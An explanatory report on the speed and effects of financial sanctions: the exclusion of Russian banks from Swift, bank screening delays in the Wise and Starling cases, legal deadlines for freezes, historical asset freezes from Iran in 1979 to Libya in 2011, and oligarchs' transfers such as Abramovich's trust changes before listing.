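The withdrawal of Western banks did the most harm, although their governments had generally not ordered them to leave. Jiao and Wei attribute the withdrawal to the banks' own view of the risks, pressure from shareholders and customers, or moral choice. Citibank alone handled almost 15 percent of Russian import transactions in 2016. Customers of Western banks that shrank in Russia relative to the banking sector as a whole cut their imports by 42 percent, compared with 11 percent for customers of those that grew. The banks may not have caused all of this difference, since customers of those that shrank probably included many Western companies that were leaving Russia anyway.

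Trade also showed signs of early withdrawal. Imports by Sberbank's customers began to fall before the bank was excluded in June, probably because people had been discussing the exclusion for weeks. But imports by customers of the first seven banks held steady until those banks were excluded. Monthly customs data could easily miss a change that came two weeks early, especially as a company may pay for goods long before or after they cross the border.

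The damage to trade was smaller outside the West, where the damage to imports also tended to fade. Jiao and Wei attribute part of this to companies paying in yuan and other non-Western currencies. They found no significant role for barter.

### Russian messages on SWIFT since 2022

Russian use of Swift kept falling long after the first exclusions. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Not a Single russian Bank Has Been Able to Regain Access to* (2025) reports 70 million messages from Russian users in 2022, 24 million in 2023, 18 million in 2024 and 8 million in the first half of 2025. Its percentages imply about 157 million in 2021, so the total fell by almost nine-tenths between 2021 and 2024. For scale, Swift's *A year of shared progress* (2025) reports a single-day record of more than 68 million messages across the whole network.

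A Russian source supports the Ukrainian intelligence service's figures on message traffic, which matters because the service has an interest in showing that sanctions work. Росфинком's *Годовой отчет 2023*, the annual report of the Russian association of financial-messaging users (Rosfinkom), also gives 24 million messages for 2023 and similar rates of decline for 2022 and 2023. No Russian source confirms the service's other claim, that 93 Russian institutions have lost access and none has regained it.

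The fall in SWIFT messages may overstate the fall in payments. Russian banks had also used SWIFT to message one another, and the Ukrainian service itself says this domestic traffic almost disappeared. Much of it probably moved to the Russian central bank's own messaging system. Rosfinkom reports that traffic there more than tripled in 2022 and doubled in 2023, to 219 million messages. By those figures, the Russian system gained more messages over the two years than SWIFT lost.

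The Russian system is less useful abroad because the foreign bank also has to be on it. By April 2025 it had 177 foreign participants from 24 countries, far fewer than SWIFT, according to Interfax (2025). Even so, the analysis site Re: Russia estimates that, after four years of war, Russia's alternative payment channels serve more than $700 billion of trade with relative success.

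## How long does a bank take to block a listed customer?

Most banks will probably block an account in a listed person's own name within a few days, and a well-organised bank can do so within hours. If the account belongs to a company he secretly owns, the block may come years later or never. Blocking a listed person is harder than stopping payments with VTB, because the bank knows which VTB account to close but has to search for the person, and any companies he owns, among what may be millions of customers.

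These estimates are rough because no public dataset appears to record how long banks take to block a customer after designation. The best evidence comes from Britain. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and other financial firms, has asked firms how long parts of the process take, and British authorities have published a few cases with exact dates.

### From the new list to the last debit card

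Suppose the UK adds Aleksandr Petrov to its sanctions list on a Tuesday morning, and a London bank holds his money. The freeze binds the bank immediately, but the list in the bank's computers doesn't yet include his name.

The government first has to add the customer to the list that banks use. The UK's sanctions office, OFSI, aims to do this within one working day of a new listing coming into force, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) against Starling Bank. The bank, or more often a company that sells it sanctions data, then loads the new entry. About two-thirds of the firms in the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) said they did this within a day of hearing of the change. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023) found that firms often set no time limit for loading and that some did not track how long it took.

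Next, software compares Petrov's name with every customer's. In the 2026 review, 76 percent of firms screened customers' names daily. A similar share screened payments at least daily, but only about six in ten of the firms that screened payments did so in real time. A firm that checks its payments overnight may find the match after the money has gone.

If a customer's name is close enough to a listed name, the software raises an alert, and an analyst compares other details such as the date of birth. About 44 percent of firms told the FCA that they resolved name alerts within one working day on average, and more than a quarter said they took three to five days.

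The bank also has to look for companies that Petrov owns or controls, which are usually not on the list. Some firms keep their own lists of such companies, but the FCA found that others struggled to trace owners through several layers of companies. In some of the suspected breaches, the link to a listed person emerged only from new information from outside the firm, so screening more often would not have shortened the delay.

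Finally, the bank has to block every way money can leave the account. At one retail bank, staff knew that a customer was under an asset freeze and put a marker on his account, but they did not know how to restrict it properly. A debit card payment and an internal transfer still went through. Another retail bank screened a payment when it first went out. The payment bounced back shortly after the original sender came under sanctions, and the bank returned the money to him instead of freezing it. Money can also leave through scheduled payments, linked savings accounts and the bank's own charges.

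A bank will block Petrov within about three days if it takes up to a day to load the list, up to another day to reach the next screening run and one working day to check the alert. If it spends five working days on the alert, it will need more than a week. If the three survey answers were unrelated, only about 22 percent of firms would load the list within a day, screen daily and clear alerts within a working day. The true share is probably higher, since a firm that is fast at one step is likely to be fast at the others, but it can't be more than 44 percent if the same firms answered all three questions.

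The time an analyst takes matters much less if the bank restricts the account as soon as the alert appears, as many firms in the 2023 review did. Others left accounts open while they investigated, and customers sometimes moved money out. The FCA identifies transfers out of an account shortly after a listing as one of the patterns in firms' breach reports, but does not give their number or value.

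### How Wise blocked an account but not its card

OFSI's *Report Concerning Breach of Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2023) gives an hour-by-hour account of one delay at Wise, a British payments company. One of Wise's business customers was owned or controlled by a person whom the UK listed in June 2022.

| Date and time | Event | Time since listing |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June, 11:05 | OFSI adds the person to its list | 0 |
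| 30 June, 00:59 | Wise's data supplier adds the name to its own list | 13 h 54 min |
| 30 June, 04:20 | Wise's software finds a possible match; Wise suspends the account but not the debit card | 17 h 15 min |
| 30 June, 07:25 | An employee of the company withdraws £250 with the card | 20 h 20 min |
| 1 July, 05:24 | A Wise agent decides the match is probably real and refers it to specialists | 1 day 18 h |
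| 4 July, 11:02 | A Wise agent blocks the card | 4 days 24 h, less 3 min |

Wise took 17 hours to stop transfers and almost exactly five days to stop the card. For the four days in between, nobody could send money from the account by bank transfer, but anyone with the card could withdraw cash or make purchases.

Most of the first 17 hours passed before the name reached Wise's supplier. Wise's software then found the customer in less than three and a half hours. The rest of the delay was in manual review. An agent looked at the alert a day later, on a Friday, but the specialists did not get to it that day and did not work over the weekend.

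Wise had deliberately left the card working because most alerts turned out to be false, and it did not want innocent customers to be unable to pay while it checked. OFSI accepted this explanation but called the policy inappropriate. It rated the breach moderately severe despite the small sum, and published its findings without imposing a fine. Wise now blocks cards as soon as a possible match appears, and its specialists work at weekends.

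A Wise spokesman said the withdrawal happened on the day of the listing, while the company was still suspending the account, LBC reported. It happened the following morning, according to OFSI's timings, three hours after Wise had suspended transfers.

The £250 is a poor guide to how much money can escape in this way, because Wise had already blocked transfers, which move money out faster than a card does. If Wise's policy had been to leave transfers open until an analyst checked the alert, the company could have emptied the account that morning.

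### False matches and missed ones

Screening software usually gives each pair of names a similarity score and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold. "Aleksandr Petrov" and "Alexander Petrov" differ by only a few letters, so they should score highly. With a high threshold, the bank may miss a listed man whose name a clerk spelled differently, but with a low one it will flag many other customers named Petrov.

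Suppose a bank has a million customers, two of whom are on the list. At a strict setting, the software flags 100 customers and finds one of the two. At a loose setting, it flags 10,000 and finds both, but only one alert in 5,000 is correct. If the bank freezes every flagged account before checking it, 9,998 customers who aren't on the list lose access to their accounts. If it waits for an analyst to check each alert, the two listed customers can keep spending in the meantime, and the queue is a hundred times longer than at the strict setting.

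In its 2023 review, the FCA found that some screening systems were so sensitive that they produced more alerts than staff could handle, while others missed listed people because of minor differences in spelling. Many firms had large backlogs of alerts, and some backlogs lasted a long time because the firms had too few people to clear them.

Ninety-five percent of the firms that told the FCA they screened had found no listed customers since 2022. An analyst at such a firm may dismiss false alerts for years without seeing a real match, which must make it easier to dismiss a real one by mistake. At one wholesale bank, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped the required escalation and let through salary payments linked to a listed shipowner's vessels.

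False matches can also be slow to undo. When OFAC revised its reporting rules in 2024, one commenter objected to making banks ask permission before releasing money they had blocked only because an American customer's name resembled one on the list.

The FCA tests firms' systems with a tool it built, which feeds them names from the UK list, some exact and some slightly altered. With exact names, 90 percent of the alerts identified the right person or organisation, compared with 75 percent with altered names. Both figures are shares of the alerts raised, so they do not directly show how many listed names produced no alert. Results improved during the testing.

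Some of the failures had simple causes. Some systems excluded one-word names and names containing digits by default, and very long names exceeded the character limit. A title could also cause a miss. If the list has "General Aleksandr Petrov" and the bank has "Aleksandr Petrov", the extra word can pull the match score below the threshold. Firms sometimes had to ask their software supplier why a name had failed. Many customer records also lacked a real date of birth, which is often the quickest way to tell apart people with similar names.

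### Five years without a working check

From July 2017, software at Starling, an app-based British bank, compared individual customers only with listed people who were UK citizens or residents. By January 2023 that meant 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK list, according to the FCA. The software would never have flagged a Russian whom Britain listed in March 2022 unless he was one of the 39.

Even for those 39, Starling screened its customers only once every 14 days, a schedule it had kept from when it was a much smaller bank. A customer listed at a random point in that cycle would have gone unchecked for a week on average, and for up to two weeks at most.

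Starling discovered the fault on 30 January 2023, when it noticed that the system had raised no sanctions alerts for individual customers since July 2022. A bank can easily go seven months without a genuine match, but a working system with millions of customers should have produced some false ones. The FCA had warned Starling in March 2021 that it was screening only against people with known UK links, but the bank took almost two more years to find the cause.

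Starling corrected the settings within 11 days and then spent two weeks rescreening all 3.5 million customers. The rescreening produced about 48,000 alerts, or about one for every 73 customers. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, reviewing them all would take 8,000 hours, or more than two weeks for 100 people. The bank found that at least one listed person had opened an account during the period the FCA investigated.

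Starling had been screening payments with software designed for customers' names, so it rechecked almost four million payments made since 2017. One in five raised an alert, and the review took 16 months. Starling found potential breaches and reported them to the authorities.

The FCA fined Starling almost £29 million, after a discount for settling. It was also penalising the bank for opening more than 54,000 accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to, so the fine is a poor measure of how serious the sanctions failure was on its own.

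### Why penalty cases are a poor sample

Wise and Starling took anywhere from hours to years to block listed customers, and neither is a reliable guide to the typical bank. Regulators don't write reports about banks that block an account within an hour, because those banks break no rule. Cases where a bank never finds its listed customer may also be missing from the record, because neither the bank nor the regulator knows about the breach. Wise's case is public because Wise reported itself, three weeks after the withdrawal.

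Penalty cases can also be out of date, because a bank may have replaced the software at fault by the time the case closes, as Starling had. The FCA took 14 months over Starling, compared with an average of 42 months for the cases it closed in 2023/24.

A breach can become known well after it happens. In 2025, 35 percent of the breaches that firms reported to the FCA involved activity from earlier years, down from 48 percent in 2024. Firms took an average of 116 days to report a possible breach after identifying it. When ownership is hidden, the delay can last years, as it did with Suleiman Kerimov's Delaware trust.

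The FCA's surveys are better evidence about ordinary firms, but the firms reported their own performance, and some could not say how long they took to resolve alerts. The sample also mixes banks with insurers, payment companies and others, while a listed person's money is likely to be concentrated in a few of them. A survey about screening speed would not detect deliberate evasion by banks.

### What the law requires

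Once a freeze is in force, a bank must normally block the target's money immediately. The deadlines officials quote are usually for something else.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, expects countries to freeze terrorists' assets "without delay". The requirement, reproduced in CFATF's *Recommendation 6*, covers people listed by the UN or by a country under a UN resolution on terrorism. Thomson Reuters' *Without delay*, a page from a financial rulebook, defines the phrase as ideally within hours of a UN designation, so that the money has no time to leave. The FATF has adjusted the definition to fit UN resolutions on weapons proliferation. The standard is meant for governments, and it does not cover the Western lists of Russian bankers and businessmen, which did not come from the UN.

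A government can use up those hours before it notifies any bank. The British Virgin Islands' financial regulator circulated an example in which a central authority sends a request to the financial intelligence unit, which verifies the names with the police and other agencies. A committee then consults a minister and prepares the order (BVI FSC, 2021). In 2023 India replaced the vague phrase with a fixed limit, telling its agencies to freeze the assets of people on the UN's terrorism lists within 24 hours, according to Firstpost's *Assets of those named by UNSC for terror funding to be frozen* (2023).

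OFAC's deadline of ten business days is for reporting a block. The period starts on the date the property "becomes blocked", according to the rule as reproduced by CustomsMobile. TURBOFAC's legal commentary *Civil Enforcement Information (FOV)* (2013) calls that wording ambiguous, but says that if a bank doesn't know it is holding a target's property, the period probably starts only when the bank actually blocks the property. On that reading, a bank that finds and blocks an account a year late, then reports it nine business days afterwards, has met the deadline. It may still have broken the law by letting the customer use the account in the meantime.

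Since 9 January 2025, *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) has required banks that offer instant euro payments to check whether any of their customers are listed. They must do this immediately after a new asset freeze takes effect, and at least once every calendar day. The regulation does not define "immediately" in hours or minutes, so the only fixed limit is the daily check. Member states must set the maximum fine for a company that breaks this rule at 10 percent or more of its annual turnover.

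### Payments that arrive in ten seconds

An instant payment must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds of the sender's bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. That is too little time to investigate a possible match, so before the regulation, banks that screened each payment rejected the ones their software flagged, although the large majority had nothing to do with a listed person.

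For instant payments, the EU now has banks check their customers against its asset-freeze lists instead of checking each payment. Neither the payer's bank nor the recipient's may check either party against the lists during the payment, because that check is unnecessary if every bank has already found its own listed customers.

The weakness is that each bank relies on the other to screen its own customers. Suppose the EU freezes a man's assets at noon, and his bank in Milan doesn't finish rescreening its customers until 5 p.m. At 3 p.m. he sends €1 million to a friend's account in Lyon. The French bank has checked that the friend isn't on the EU list, but it may not check the sender, in which case it credits the money within ten seconds. Under the old system, its software might have flagged the sender and rejected the payment.

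The French bank can still screen the payment against other countries' lists, such as OFAC's, which may be enough to stop it if the United States has listed the same man. The bank can also stop payments that look like money laundering.

When payments were slower, a bank that took a day to find a listed customer could still stop some of them before they settled. With instant payments, a delay of one minute can be enough for the customer to move the whole balance. Euro-area banks have had to let customers send instant payments since October 2025, while payment and e-money companies there have until April 2027. Banks must report each year what share of instant payments they rejected because of EU asset freezes, but the regulation does not require them to report how long they took to find a listed customer.

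## How fast were freezes before 2022?

The United States could freeze a foreign government's money within hours long before 2022. President Carter signed the order freezing Iranian assets in 1979 a little over three hours after the news that prompted it. President George H. W. Bush signed the orders freezing Iraqi and Kuwaiti assets in 1990 less than 12 hours after news of the invasion. The amounts frozen varied far more than the speed. US institutions blocked at least $30 billion of Libyan money in three days in 2011, while governments worldwide froze only about $112 million of suspected terrorist money in the three months after the attacks of September 11.

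| Case | Warning | Time to the order | Sum caught | Where it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, November 1979 | Ten days of crisis, and a US ban on Iranian oil two days earlier | 3 h 15 min from news that Iran would withdraw its money | About $6 billion by the first estimate, over $7.7 billion by the next | More than half in foreign branches and subsidiaries of US banks |
| Iraq and Kuwait, August 1990 | None from Washington, but Iraq knew its own plans | Under 12 h from news of the invasion | "Billions", with no exact early figure | In the US or held by US persons |
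| Terrorist networks, September 2001 | The attacks themselves | 12 days from the attacks | About $112 million worldwide in three months | Small accounts in many countries |
| Libya, February 2011 | A notice to banks the day before, and a public announcement a few hours before | Hours from the announcement | At least $30 billion in three days, about $38 billion by November | Mostly state money at US institutions |

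### Iran and the order that was ready in advance

On 4 November 1979, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Three days later, government lawyers advised that the president could block Iran's assets in the United States, and on 11 November they set out the steps for an immediate freeze. Officials started drafting the order several days before Carter signed it. He had also asked leading banks to watch for movements in Iranian government accounts, according to Time's *Iran*.

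Iran then triggered the freeze when its acting foreign minister, Abolhassan Banisadr, announced that it would withdraw its money from American banks. According to one account, repeated in the Justice Department's history of the crisis, a Treasury watch officer read the news in a French wire report at 4:45 a.m. on 14 November. After confirming that no withdrawals had been made, the Treasury secretary, William Miller, woke Carter at 5:45. Carter's aides then telephoned American bankers and several foreign governments, including Saudi Arabia's, to assure them that the United States would not freeze anyone else's money, and Carter signed the freeze order at 8:00.

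So the famous three hours followed a week of legal work. Iran also probably could not have emptied its accounts that day. On 19 November, the Treasury estimated that Iran had over $4 billion in foreign branches and subsidiaries of US banks and over $1 billion in banks inside the United States. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York held another $1.2 billion, mainly in US government securities, and $600 million in gold. The rest was with the Treasury and private companies. *Why did Chase move so fast?*, a Euromoney article by Field and Adam, cites an Iranian source who said that only about $1 billion was available on demand. Iran could have sold the securities quickly at a discount, but most of its deposits were for fixed terms.

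If the source was right, Iran could have withdrawn about $2.2 billion, a little over a quarter of the total, at short notice. It could have withdrawn somewhat more if it had found a buyer for the gold. Without a freeze, it would have received the rest as the deposits matured over the following months.

The US government did not know the total value of the Iranian government assets on the day it froze them, as the White House's *Blocking Iranian Government Property Announcement on the President's Action* (1979) acknowledged. Press reports at the time put it at $6 billion, the items in the Treasury's estimate five days after the freeze add up to over $7.7 billion, and the figure people usually quote now is about $12 billion.

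The money abroad was the hardest to keep frozen. A dollar deposit at Citibank's London branch was subject to English law, but Carter's order barred Citibank from paying it out. Six days after the freeze, an Iranian state bank sued the London arm of American Express's bank over a £1 million deposit that had fallen due. The US government licensed the release of non-dollar deposits, and the bank repaid the money the next day. Iran's central bank later sued the London branches of five large US banks for about $3 billion. Those dollars stayed frozen for 14 months, until the United States and Iran settled the hostage crisis in January 1981. The settlement made the cases moot, so the courts never decided whether the freeze applied abroad.

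The banks also took some of the deposits to cover Iran's debts to them, which is called a set-off. If Iran had $100 million at an American bank and owed it $80 million, the bank could take the $80 million and leave Iran with $20 million. The Treasury's first rules on 14 November forbade set-offs, but later that day it allowed them against deposits in foreign branches. Citibank made set-offs the same day and three other New York banks did so within the next two days, apparently without separating foreign deposits from domestic ones. European bankers suspected that at least one big American bank had frozen Iran's money before Carter gave the order, but Field and Adam do not name the bank.

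The freeze also caused a default on a $500 million loan to Iran. On 5 November, the day after the embassy fell, Iran's central bank had told Chase Manhattan to pay just over $4 million of interest on 15 November from its account in New York. The freeze stopped that payment. Chase then polled the other lenders, most of them American, and demanded repayment of the whole loan. The four non-American lenders were furious because the money for the interest was already at Chase.

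### Iraq and Kuwait: freezing the victim's money too

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. President George H. W. Bush signed two orders that morning, according to MEES's *Industrialized Countries Move Quickly to Freeze Kuwaiti Assets* (1990). One blocked the Iraqi government's property and banned trade with Iraq. The other blocked Kuwait's property, with the Kuwaiti government's approval, to keep it out of Iraqi hands, according to the White House (1990).

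The second order, *Executive Order 12723* (Bush, 1990), covered "any entity purporting to be the Government of Kuwait". This was a sensible precaution, because Iraq set up a puppet government within days. Without the block, an American bank could have received payment instructions from two rival Kuwaiti governments and had to guess which to follow. The real government could still use its money under licences, and OFAC and other agencies audited the licensed accounts.

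The rest of Iraq's property took more work to block, and Bush (1991), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, describes an intensive search for it. On Sunday 5 August, three days after the order, officials served blocking notices on agents of Iraqi Airways at four locations. The UN Security Council made sanctions compulsory for all countries the next day.

Iraq had chosen the date of the invasion, so it could have withdrawn its money in July without alerting anyone. There seems to be no reliable public figure for how much it withdrew. The Los Angeles Times' *Sanctions Affect Billions in Assets* reported only that the measures affected billions of dollars, a figure that includes Kuwait's assets.

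The 1990 freeze on Iraqi assets was about as fast as a freeze can be, but it could only cover money Iraq already had. *Foreign Regimes' Assets* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the United States had taken ownership of $1.9 billion in frozen Iraqi assets to help pay for rebuilding Iraq. Other countries had handed over $847 million and still held another $2.9 billion, bringing the total to about $5.6 billion. GAO estimated that Saddam Hussein's government made $10.1 billion from oil smuggling, surcharges and illicit commissions from 1997 to 2002 alone.

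### Why Libya lost billions and terrorists lost millions

Libya's leader, Muammar Qadhafi, began attacking protesters in February 2011. The White House held back while American citizens were still in the country, according to the Lincoln Daily News (2011). On Friday 25 February, shortly after the last embassy staff had flown out, a spokesman said that officials were drafting sanctions. The freeze took effect at 8 p.m. Washington time that day, according to Obama's (2011) *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on the Executive Order Blocking Property*.

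Libyan officials therefore had a few hours of explicit notice, late on a Friday night in Tripoli, with the banks closed, though they had known for days that sanctions were possible. The Treasury's financial-crime unit had sent American banks an advisory the day before, according to Holland & Knight's *United States Imposes Sanctions on Qadhafi Family and the Libyan Government* (2011).

Courthouse News reported that banks had blocked at least $30 billion by Monday, which a Treasury official called the largest amount ever frozen under a US sanctions order. The total passed $32 billion by 11 March, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Designates Senior Officials of the Government of Libya* (2011), and reached about $38 billion by late November. Banks had therefore blocked nearly four-fifths of the November total within three days.

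Banks began freezing Libyan assets without an official list of the state's companies and funds. The order covered the whole Libyan government and everything it controlled, but OFAC's *Identification of Thirty Entities as Government of Libya Entities* (2011) dates the first 16 names to 15 March and the other 14 to 22 March. Over the first weekend, compliance officers from more than a dozen banks pooled what they knew and drew up their own list of nearly 200 Libyan entities, partly from old sanctions lists. OFAC also issued a licence with the order, allowing business with Libyan-owned banks incorporated in other countries, and had to clarify it a week later.

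The banks did not need a list because the money was easy to recognise. Much of it belonged to the central bank and state funds, which had little reason to hide their ownership after Washington lifted its earlier sanctions on Libya in 2004. The head of Libya's sovereign wealth fund had told American diplomats that several US banks managed between $300 million and $500 million in Libyan assets, according to a leaked cable reported by Newsday.

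The money was also concentrated. *Libyan Sanctions Case Study* (2015), an audit by the Treasury Department's inspector general, counted 1,160 records of blocked and rejected Libyan transactions by July 2012. Even if all of them were blocks, the average block was about $33 million.

President George W. Bush signed the main US order against terrorist finance, which listed 27 names, on 23 September 2001, 12 days after the September 11 attacks. A UN monitoring group reported in 2002 that governments had frozen about $112 million in the first three months and only about $10 million in the next eight. The early freezes probably caught groups, charities and businesses that intelligence agencies already knew about, and investigators then had to find the others one at a time.

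By 2004, the United Nations had listed nearly 300 people and organisations in this campaign, according to GAO. Banks struggled to match the names to customers because officials often lacked a correct spelling or date of birth, and sometimes had classified these details to protect a source. Banks don't need a date of birth to freeze the account of a state institution such as the Central Bank of Libya.

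The sums that mattered were also small. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the September 11 plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000. A single $500,000 account could have paid for it, but if banks had overlooked an account of that size in the Libyan freeze, the $38 billion total would not have changed noticeably.

The Libyan figures still don't show how long individual banks took. OIG's auditors looked at 284 reports that OFAC had entered in its database more than 30 days after the bank acted, so their sample was more likely to include late reports. OFAC hadn't recorded when reports arrived, and the auditors could work out the date for only 109 of them. Of these, 25 had arrived 16 days or more after the bank acted. OFAC later explained 13 of the 25. Ten came from a bank that had used the wrong email address, and they took more than 250 days to reach OFAC. The money was presumably frozen throughout,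 but the government had no report of it.

### Iranian banks and SWIFT in 2012

SWIFT cut off sanctioned banks for the first time in March 2012. The EU adopted the ban on 15 March, and SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian institutions two days later. In 2022, the first Russian banks had ten days between the regulation and the cut-off.

But Iran had much more warning before the decision. American senators had been pressing for a cut-off since at least early February, and SWIFT had said in mid-February that it was ready to comply. An Iranian bank that still had unfrozen money in Europe had several weeks to move it.

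Most of the affected banks probably had little left to move, because the EU applied the ban to banks whose assets it had already frozen. President Obama had also frozen property in the United States belonging to Iran's government, central bank and other financial institutions, according to Courthouse News' *All Iranian Government Assets in U.S. Frozen*. The cut-off made it harder for Iran to use money that those freezes didn't cover, although some foreign banks had already spent years processing Iranian payments unlawfully.

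Fortune (2015) reported that an official at Iran's central bank had that year put the foreign assets blocked by the nuclear sanctions at $89.6 billion, excluding those in the United States. That is more than twice the Libyan total, but it resulted from several kinds of sanctions over several years, so it does not measure the effect of SWIFT's action in March 2012.

### Rusal and the cost of freezing a supplier

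The United States moved just as quickly against the Russian aluminium company Rusal, but then delayed the consequences for most of a year. On 6 April 2018, the day it listed Suleiman Kerimov, OFAC also listed the businessman Oleg Deripaska and companies he controlled, including Rusal. The block took effect immediately, but OFAC gave Rusal's existing customers until 5 June to wind down their business with the company.

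Rusal made about 6 percent of the world's aluminium. The price of the metal rose by about 30 percent within two weeks as buyers looked for other suppliers. Rusal also owned a refinery in Ireland that supplied European smelters with the alumina they turn into aluminium, so the damage threatened factories whose only connection with Deripaska was buying from his company.

On 23 April, 17 days after the listing, the Treasury moved the deadline to 23 October. It extended the deadline five more times, finally to 28 January 2019. On 27 January it took Rusal off the list, after Deripaska agreed to cut his stake in the parent company from about 70 percent to less than 45 percent. Deripaska himself stayed on the list. Rusal was under sanctions for almost ten months, but its existing customers never had to stop buying.

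A New York bank could freeze Libya's deposits with little effect on anyone outside Libya, but freezing Rusal meant that a carmaker in Germany might run short of metal. OFAC could have enforced the original deadline, but much of the harm would have fallen on American allies and manufacturers, and Deripaska might have given up less if he had expected Washington to back down anyway.

This limits how fast a freeze can be, even with better screening software. If a target supplies something hard to replace, the government has to wait for buyers to find alternatives or exempt the trade, as governments did with Russian energy in 2022. A government can prepare by helping buyers switch before it acts, but that would also warn the target.

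### What the fast freezes had in common

The freezes of Iranian, Iraqi and Libyan money were fast because the targets were governments that held property in their own names, at institutions that obeyed American orders. US law already gave the president the power to act, so officials needed only a decision and a short text. Making the decision usually took longer than drafting the text. Carter waited ten days after the US embassy in Tehran was seized, and Obama waited for an aeroplane to leave Tripoli. The 2022 freeze of the Russian central bank's reserves fits the same pattern.

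None of these official accounts gives a reliable figure for what the target had moved before the freeze. The Treasury spent at most an hour, before dawn, checking for Iranian withdrawals in 1979, and the $38 billion figure for Libya covers only what banks froze. Qadhafi's government may have moved a great deal of money out earlier that month.

These cases are also an unrepresentative sample. People remember freezes that were large or dramatic, and officials have more reason to describe the ones that went well. The United States froze assets linked to 12 countries between 1979 and 2004, by GAO's count, but most of these freezes rarely come up in discussions of speed. OFAC officials called the Libyan programme "an extraordinary success story" but told GAO's auditors that they didn't have the resources to write the history of every programme.

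Older and less famous freezes left much worse records. GAO's *Treasury Should Keep Better Track Of Blocked Foreign Assets* (1980) found that Treasury officials often did not know what they had blocked, who owned it or where it was. Treasury's estimate of $140 million in Vietnamese assets counted $21 million twice. When the United States settled its claims with China in 1979, it left out assets worth more than $10 million when they were frozen in 1951, because nobody could find them.

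## How much did owners move before they were listed?

Russian owners are known to have made large transfers worth roughly $10 billion in total around the time of the 2022 invasion. Only about $4 billion of that clearly changed hands before the owner was listed, all of it in trusts linked to Roman Abramovich. For most of the rest, the known dates are too vague to show whether the transfer or the listing came first. The total leaves out companies whose value is unclear and owners whose transfers never came to light, so the true figure could be much higher.

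| Owner | Asset | Recipient | Transfer | Listing | Did it stay free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Abramovich | Ten trusts, at least $4 billion | His seven children | Early Feb 2022 | UK 10 March, EU 15 March | Unclear |
| Roman Abramovich | Art trust, $963 million | His ex-wife's share rose from 50% to 51% | 4 Feb 2022 | As above | Not frozen by September 2023 |
| German Khan and Alexei Kuzmichev | Shares in Alfa-Bank's parent group, over $4 billion | A business partner | March 2022 | EU 15 March | The company stayed below the 50% threshold |
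| Alexei Mordashov | Most of his stake in the travel group TUI, €1.4 billion | A company controlled by the mother of his children | By early April 2022 | EU 28 Feb | Under investigation in Germany |
| Andrei Melnichenko | Holdings in EuroChem and SUEK | Unclear | By early April 2022 | EU 9 March | Unclear |
| Petr Aven | $5 million in cash | A company run by his property manager | Begun 28 Feb 2022 | EU 28 Feb, UK 15 March | It arrived, but a court later froze linked accounts |
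| Alisher Usmanov | British homes and a yacht | Family trusts | "Long ago", by his account | EU 28 Feb, UK 3 March | Disputed |

### Abramovich's ten trusts

According to OCCRP's *Leak Unveils Russian Oligarch Abramovich's $1 Billion Art Collection* (2023), a report by a network of investigative journalists, the terms of the trust that held Abramovich's art changed about three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Days earlier, the British government had warned businessmen close to the Kremlin that an invasion could bring sanctions against them, and the US government made similar threats. Britain did not list Abramovich until two weeks after the invasion began.

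Abramovich, who then owned Chelsea Football Club, kept much of his wealth in trusts. Trustees legally hold a trust's property for the benefit of its beneficiaries, and can often change the beneficiaries by signing a deed. They don't have to sell anything or move money between banks, so billions of dollars can pass to new beneficiaries in an afternoon without triggering a bank's payment screening.

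In early February 2022, Abramovich's seven children became the majority beneficiaries of ten trusts that held at least $4 billion. The Guardian found this in files leaked from MeritServus, the Cypriot firm that ran the trusts, according to the Moscow Times' *Abramovich's Trusts Reorganized Before Russia Sanctions*. The children's combined share ranged from 51 to 100 percent across the trusts. If they had owned nothing before, between about $2 billion and $4 billion moved to them, depending on how much of each trust they received.

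One of the trusts, Grano, was in Jersey. Two of the adult children were Lithuanian citizens when they became its beneficiaries, according to OCCRP's *Abramovich's Kids, Lithuanian Citizens, Shield His Wealth from Sanctions* (2023), which says there was nothing illegal about the transfer. But it dates the transfer to "February and March". Britain listed Abramovich on 10 March, and anything he did after that would raise a different legal question.

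Some of the money was at banks that follow Western sanctions. Burroughes (2023) cites the Guardian's finding that UBS and Barclays held at least $940 million for the trusts and for Abramovich's companies before the invasion. OCCRP's *Credit Suisse Banked Abramovich Fortune Held in Secret Offshore Companies* describes letters in which MeritServus told banks that Abramovich was the beneficiary of another of his trusts, HF. A new deed does not remove such a letter from a bank's files, so a cautious bank might have blocked the account anyway.

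Neither Abramovich nor MeritServus would answer the Guardian's questions about the changes, and MeritServus cited privacy laws. Abramovich denies having financial ties to the Kremlin and challenged the EU's sanctions in court. Britain sanctioned MeritServus in April 2023.

### The one percent of an art collection

The art trust, called Ermis, held more than 300 works, including paintings by Picasso, Monet and Degas. It was set up in 2010 for Abramovich alone. In January 2021 the trustees added his ex-wife, the collector Dasha Zhukova, as an equal beneficiary. On 4 February 2022 they signed a deed that raised her share to 51 percent, and a second deed later that month barred Abramovich from increasing his, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

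The deed transferred only one percent of the collection, or about $10 million of the $963 million valuation in the sales documents. But under the 50 percent rule, that transfer could determine whether the other $953 million was frozen too.

It is less clear whether the deed made any difference in practice. Cutting Abramovich's share from exactly half to 49 percent would have mattered if the United States had listed him, but it did not, reportedly because Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had advised the White House that Abramovich might be useful as a go-between in peace talks. Britain did list him, but his old share was already just under its slightly higher threshold. The trustees may have been preparing for an American listing, or they may have wanted a margin for error. Tom Keatinge, a sanctions specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told reporters that cutting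 the share would have been attractive under any version of the rule.

The trustees of Ermis, and the "protectors" who supervised them, were a mix of Abramovich's employees and MeritServus directors. Britain or an EU government could therefore have argued that he still controlled the trust, but as of September 2023 neither Britain nor any EU government had frozen the collection. Officials may not have known about the collection. A Ukrainian government database of art owned by Russian oligarchs listed only four works linked to Abramovich.

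The sanctions seemed to have some effect on the collection, because the trust no longer appeared able to lend works to museums. OCCRP could not establish where the paintings were.

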